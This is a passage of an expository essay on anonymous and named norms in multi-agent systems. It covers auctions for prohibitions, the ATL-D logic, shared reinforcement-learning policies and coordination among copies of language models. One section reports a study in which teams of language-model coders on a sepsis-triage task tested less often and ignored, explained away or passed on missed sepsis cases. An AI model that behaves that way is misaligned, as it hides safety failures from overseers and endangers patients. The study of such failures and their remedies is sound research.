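In practice, only the agents know their costs, and they may exaggerate to get more money. The designer therefore runs an auction in which each agent reports its cost per prohibition. For each prohibition, the designer pays the highest cost the agent could have reported without the designer dropping it. Suppose an agent faces three prohibitions, and the designer would drop one if the reported cost rose above 12 and the other two if it rose above 20. The agent receives 12 + 20 + 20 = 52. Exaggerating doesn't change this payment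 unless the reported cost rises above 12, and then the agent loses at least one payment that would have more than covered its cost.

Because these payments exceed the reported costs, the designer has to be more sparing with prohibitions. When comparing laws, the designer adds a margin to each reported cost. The size of the margin depends on how likely different costs are. If every cost from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, adding the margin doubles the reported cost. The law in the fourth row would then score 106 − 100 = 6, below the 32 for having no law.

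Under this scheme, no agent gains by misreporting its cost. The scheme also gives the designer the highest expected profit of any truthful scheme that agents would willingly join. It assumes that every prohibition costs a given agent the same amount. The payment makes the deal worth accepting, but an agent could still take the money and break the rule if nobody can tell who broke it.

Choosing the best law is FP^NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The paper translates the choice into an integer linear program, a type of optimization problem with fast commercial solvers. But the program grows with the number of transitions in the system, and an ordinary concurrent game structure has one transition for every joint action. For 100 workers and two tasks, that means 2^100 transitions, so this method needs a more compact model to handle large populations.

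### Granting and removing actions

ATL-D, a logic from April 2026 by Galimullin and colleagues, puts the norm inside the formula that a program checks, while most of this work keeps it outside. An example is "after robot 1 loses the action 'left', the tank cannot reach the balcony". Removing an action works like an anonymous norm if it applies to all agents, and like a norm with names if it applies to only some of them.

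One half of ATL-D can only grant actions, and the other can only remove them. Each half alone is strictly more expressive than ATL, but neither can express everything the other can. Two simple examples, close to the published ones, show why.

- **Granting:** An agent is in a lit room and can only wait. In one version, a switch that it has no access to would turn off the light. In the other, the switch does nothing. Everything the agent can do now is the same in both versions, and it has no action to spare, so removals change nothing. But "after the agent gains access to the switch, it can turn off the light" is true only in the first version.
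- **Removing:** An agent has a red button and a green one. In one version the red button turns off the light and the green one does nothing, and in the other version it is the reverse. Since the agent already has both actions, granting them changes nothing, and plain ATL ignores which button has which effect. But "after the agent loses the red button, it can turn off the light" is true only in the second version.

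The published proof for granting needs a small correction. The agent already has the extra action in only one of the proof's two systems. ATL-D can also express "this agent has this action", so a formula can distinguish the two systems without granting anything. The proof works if the agent lacks the action in both systems, as in the example with the switch.

Checking an ATL-D formula takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some sequence of changes, up to a given length, achieves a goal is NP-complete, even if the designer may only grant actions or only remove them. As with the auction, these results assume a model that lists every joint action. In an anonymous system, however, the matching method should work here too, because it needs only each agent's list of available actions, and grants and removals change only those lists.

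Checking is harder (Δ₂ᵖ-complete) in an extended version of the logic that covers what agents know. Suppose the two robots with the oxygen tank are in the salon, but robot 1 cannot tell the salon from the balcony and robot 2 cannot tell it from the patient's room. Both robots must move right to reach the patient in one step, but robot 2 cannot yet do so.

If the designer grants "right" to robot 2 everywhere, the robots still don't know which way to go. If the designer grants it only in the salon and tells both robots about this condition, they learn where they are and can go straight to the patient.

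## Teams of learning agents and language models

In the examples so far, somebody writes the norm, but agents can also learn how to behave through reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy. The policy is the function that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action. Engineers often train one policy for a whole team, so that every agent learns from the others' experience. If all the agents observe the same things and no agent can tell which one it is, the shared policy works like an anonymous norm, except that it can leave the choice of action to chance.

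### One policy for the whole team

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a small game to show how much reward a team can lose when its agents share a policy. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. Otherwise it earns nothing.

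If the shared policy leaves nothing to chance, all the agents choose the same number and the team fails. The best random policy takes a short calculation:

1. Let each agent choose 0 with probability p, independently of the others.
2. The first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1 with probability p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2).
3. The reverse has the same probability, so the team succeeds with probability 2 × (p(1 − p))^(n/2).
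4. Since p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/4, the best success rate is 2 × (1/4)^(n/2), or 2/2^n.

If all the agents share one policy, the team's best chance of success is 12.5% with four agents and about 0.2% with ten. If each agent has its own policy, the first half of the agents can always choose 0 and the second half 1, so the team always succeeds.

The figure for ten agents is so low partly because the game distinguishes between agents. With four agents, it rewards the choices 0, 0, 1, 1 but not 0, 1, 0, 1, although two agents choose each number in both cases. If the game rewarded every even split, the system would be anonymous, and the best shared policy would succeed with probability (n choose n/2)/2^n.

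| Agents | The two fixed halves must differ | Any even split counts | Policies that differ by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 100% |
| 100 | About 1 in 6 × 10^29 | 8.0% | 100% |

In the anonymous version, quadrupling the number of agents roughly halves the chance of success. The two tasks that need exactly 80 and 20 workers pose a similar problem. If each of the 100 workers picks task 1 with probability 0.8, they produce the profile (80,20) about 10% of the time, and no other shared probability gives a better chance. Like the coin-tossing philosophers, these agents can break the symmetry by chance but cannot guarantee the outcome.

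### Adding an identifier

The usual remedy is to give the policy an extra input, a list of n numbers with a 1 in the agent's place and 0 elsewhere. The shared policy can then follow the rule "choose 0 if you are in the first half, and 1 otherwise", which always succeeds. All the agents still run the same program, but each now gives it its own name as an input.

Agents do not always learn such a rule in training. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two games in which n agents choose among n actions for ten steps, and everyone sees the previous step's choices. The first game rewards agents for choosing different actions. An agent earns 1 if nobody else picks its action, and 1/k if k agents pick it. In the second game, each agent earns 1 only if all pick the same action. The table shows the average reward after training, and its last row gives the calculated average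 for agents that choose uniformly at random.

| Policy | Should differ, 4 agents | Should differ, 16 agents | Should match, 4 agents | Should match, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no identifier | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared, with identifier | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Separate for each agent | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Random choice | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The identifier helped in the first game, where the agents had to differ, and hurt in the second, where they had to match. Without it, the agents all chose the same action, which in the first game gives each a reward of 1/n. With 16 agents, separate policies did no better than random choice in either game, so their lead in the first game is not evidence that they learned to divide the labour. The shared policy with an identifier could in principle score 1 in both games, but it did worse than random choice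 in the first.

Tessera and colleagues attribute much of this to interference during training. An update that teaches agent 1 to choose one action can undo what agent 2 has learned, because both updates change the same network. The network did better at the first game when it received only the identifier, without the previous choices. In a one-shot version, where agents have no previous choices to observe, the identifier kept performance close to the optimum even as the team grew. Their method uses a second network to turn each identifier into a separate set of policy weights. It performed as well as separate policies on a task in which four agents must collect different pieces of food.

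Identifiers can also make training less stable. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a shared network to reach a single goal on a grid. With identifiers, they coordinated reliably on small, uncrowded grids, but training became unstable or the agents jammed on larger or more crowded ones. Removing the identifiers eliminated both the instability and the reliable coordination.

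Identifiers can also prevent a trained policy from running with a different number of agents, a problem similar to the open-system objection to numbered robots. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) describes an "Agent ID Dilemma" in which identifiers stabilize training on a fixed network, but a list with one place per agent also fixes the size of the policy's input. The paper proposes a policy that depends on an agent's place in the network rather than its identity, which makes it a position rule.

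In teams of language models, a shared policy can also learn slowly for reasons unrelated to names. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), models with different roles usually learned faster with separate policies. The role that made the final decision wrote much shorter outputs than the others, and the training method gave it too much weight. When the researchers corrected this weighting in one configuration, the shared policy learned almost as fast as separate policies and reached about the same peak.

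Assigned roles can slow learning. In all six comparisons in *MARFT* (2025), teams without role descriptions earned higher rewards over most of training than teams with preset roles. *MARFT* calls the teams without role descriptions anonymous, but their prompts still indicated each agent's position in the team, which is something like a name.

### Copies of one language model

Language models with the same weights and prompt are in much the same situation as agents with a shared policy. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and others had to give a different one.

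| Pair | Same answer when they had to match | Same answer when they had to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 53% | 9% |

Copies of a model are therefore unusually good at matching each other's answers and poor at giving different ones. Pairing different models helps them give different answers, so other differences between agents can partly replace names. Chance can also partly replace names. Models gave different answers more often when they were told to list many answers and pick one at random. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, also helped them give different answers, but it made them worse at matching.

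In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model played one-shot games without communicating. A score of 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the result of a standard equilibrium without coordination, and −1 is the worst. When the copies had to choose different actions, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two copies that choose from the same probabilities cannot differ so reliably, so the successful copies probably used some asymmetry, perhaps that one was player 1 and the other player 2.

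A name does not help agents coordinate, however, unless a rule connects it to an action. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies of a model collect eight balls without communicating. A copy could take a ball only if the other did not reach for it at the same moment. Labelling the copies "Leader" and "Follower" made no difference. With the temperature at zero, they never finished the task, because both reached for the same ball, collided, reconsidered in the same way and collided again.

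Yuan and colleagues then instructed each copy to work out from the scene how the whole team should divide the targets, and to take the part that matched its label. Across their benchmark, which also includes targets that the copies must take together, this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for copies that tried to predict each other's choices. In effect, the copies independently derived the same non-anonymous norm.

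In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), a team's division of labour depends on a single prohibition addressed to one agent, the Planner. When the researchers deleted the role instructions, every agent asserted its own final answer, which was a change only for the Planner. But the new prompt also asked every agent for its current answer, so the experiment did more than lift the prohibition.

### Naming a safety lead

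Rules written in words can also assign duties that an agent might neglect. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of language models with single models on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical specifications. Agents with narrow subtasks tended to drop constraints that applied to the whole project.

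In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and remedies. In their main task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must catch at least 27 of them to reach 95%. That costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the program cannot meet both goals. The safety score is the share of cases caught. The researchers wanted teams to make the same trade-off between safety and cost as a single agent, not to reach a perfect score.

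In a second task, agents write a program that recommends 50 news articles and must balance views against misinformation. A third task covers ten consulting proposals. The researchers ran all the tasks with five Claude models. In the two software tasks, a team had eight coders and a manager who divided up the work. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

On the sepsis task, teams of Claude Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17.

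To find out why, the researchers had a language model check the transcripts for whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any noticed harmful results and whether any tried to fix them. Agents in teams tested less often. When they noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, they were more likely to ignore this, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

Neither group chat nor peer review reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Two other remedies come close to an anonymous and a non-anonymous version of the same duty. In the first, every coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and had to fix any problem it saw, whoever had written the code. In the second, the manager gave this responsibility to one coder, the safety lead. On the sepsis task, the shared duty did not close the gap, but appointing a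 safety lead closed it for most models.

Another remedy stated the rule without naming anyone responsible. The manager wrote a document with safety requirements for the whole system and gave it to all the coders. The table shows the estimated gains over an ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points. The middle column shows how much the estimated sepsis gain shrinks after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing.

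| Change | Sepsis gain | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing | News gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, the lead seems to work mainly by making sure someone checks and repairs the program. The document barely changed how often agents did this, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. On the news task, the lead alone added almost nothing, and the document, which addresses everyone alike, helped more. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy on both tasks.

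Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the sepsis task, a lead raised the score by 79 points with Mythos Preview but did not help with Opus 4.1. On the consulting task, however, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's.

The researchers assigned the lead and the document at random, so the gains are causal effects. They only observed the checking and fixing, so the middle column is weaker evidence about why the remedies worked. All the models came from one company, and other models may respond differently.

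### Expressive power and attention

The success of the safety lead does not show that rules with names can express more. If every coder had obeyed the shared duty, the would-be lead would have checked and repaired the program too. A rule for everyone would have been enough, as with the computer processes and their "general". Naming a lead might still help if eight coders repairing the same files got in each other's way, but the experiment does not isolate this effect.

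Naming an agent mainly affected whether any agent did the job. The formal models take the compliance set as given and determine what a norm achieves with it, but in these teams the wording of the norm seems to have affected who complied. In theory, a shared duty is more robust than one assigned to a single lead, because any one diligent coder can fulfil it, whereas the lead is a necessary coalition of one. But when eight agents share a duty, each may leave it to the others.

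By contrast, in the game where half the agents must choose 0, agents usually fail even when they follow a shared policy perfectly. A designer can tell the two kinds of case apart by asking whether the team would still fail if every agent followed the anonymous rule exactly. If so, names add expressive power. Otherwise, any benefit from names must come from something else, such as better compliance, easier learning or less duplicated work.

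The experiments with copies of one model involve both kinds of limit. Without names or some other difference between two copies, no rule can guarantee that they choose different cities. But if they chose uniformly at random from a list of 100 cities, they would agree only 1% of the time. The 27% agreement that Ballestero and colleagues found is therefore mostly due to the copies randomizing poorly.

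### Distinct and lasting identities

A rule for a named agent works only if the name identifies a single agent and that agent can tell the rule applies to it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, a central program met both conditions by giving each agent its own role and conversation and delivering the manager's instructions to the right coder. Agents from different companies that meet on the internet may have no such program.

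Under the definition in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), every agent in a given domain must have a value for an identifier, and no two agents may have the same value. The paper favours cryptographically generated identifiers because they can be unique worldwide without a central issuer.

It also describes "partial identifiers", attributes that distinguish groups of agents but not individuals. The name of the underlying model can be one. A rule for "agents that run on Opus 4.7" applies equally to all copies of that model, so it cannot divide work among them. Partial identifiers work like the roles that Pedersen and colleagues gave to sensors.

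Some rules also need agents to have lasting identities. A rota can share an unpopular task fairly only if the agent that did it on Monday is still recognizable on Tuesday. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found that synergy among language models, a measure of how far their contributions complement each other, depended on the agents keeping their identities over time.

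This is harder to ensure with software agents than with people. If an operator starts two agents from the same saved state, both may act as the safety lead. A fresh copy that replaces the lead may have no record that it has inherited the duty.

Enforcement requires linking an agent to someone accountable for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes identifiers for individual running instances, along with "identity binding", which authenticates an existing legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions. The link is useful because AI agents are not legal entities, and it doesn't require making the person's identity public.

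Much of this infrastructure was still missing in April 2026. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covered the whole process of delegating work to an agent, and no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. These gaps affect anonymous rules too. A robot can keep to the right without knowing its own number, but enforcing the rule requires finding out which robot drove on the left.
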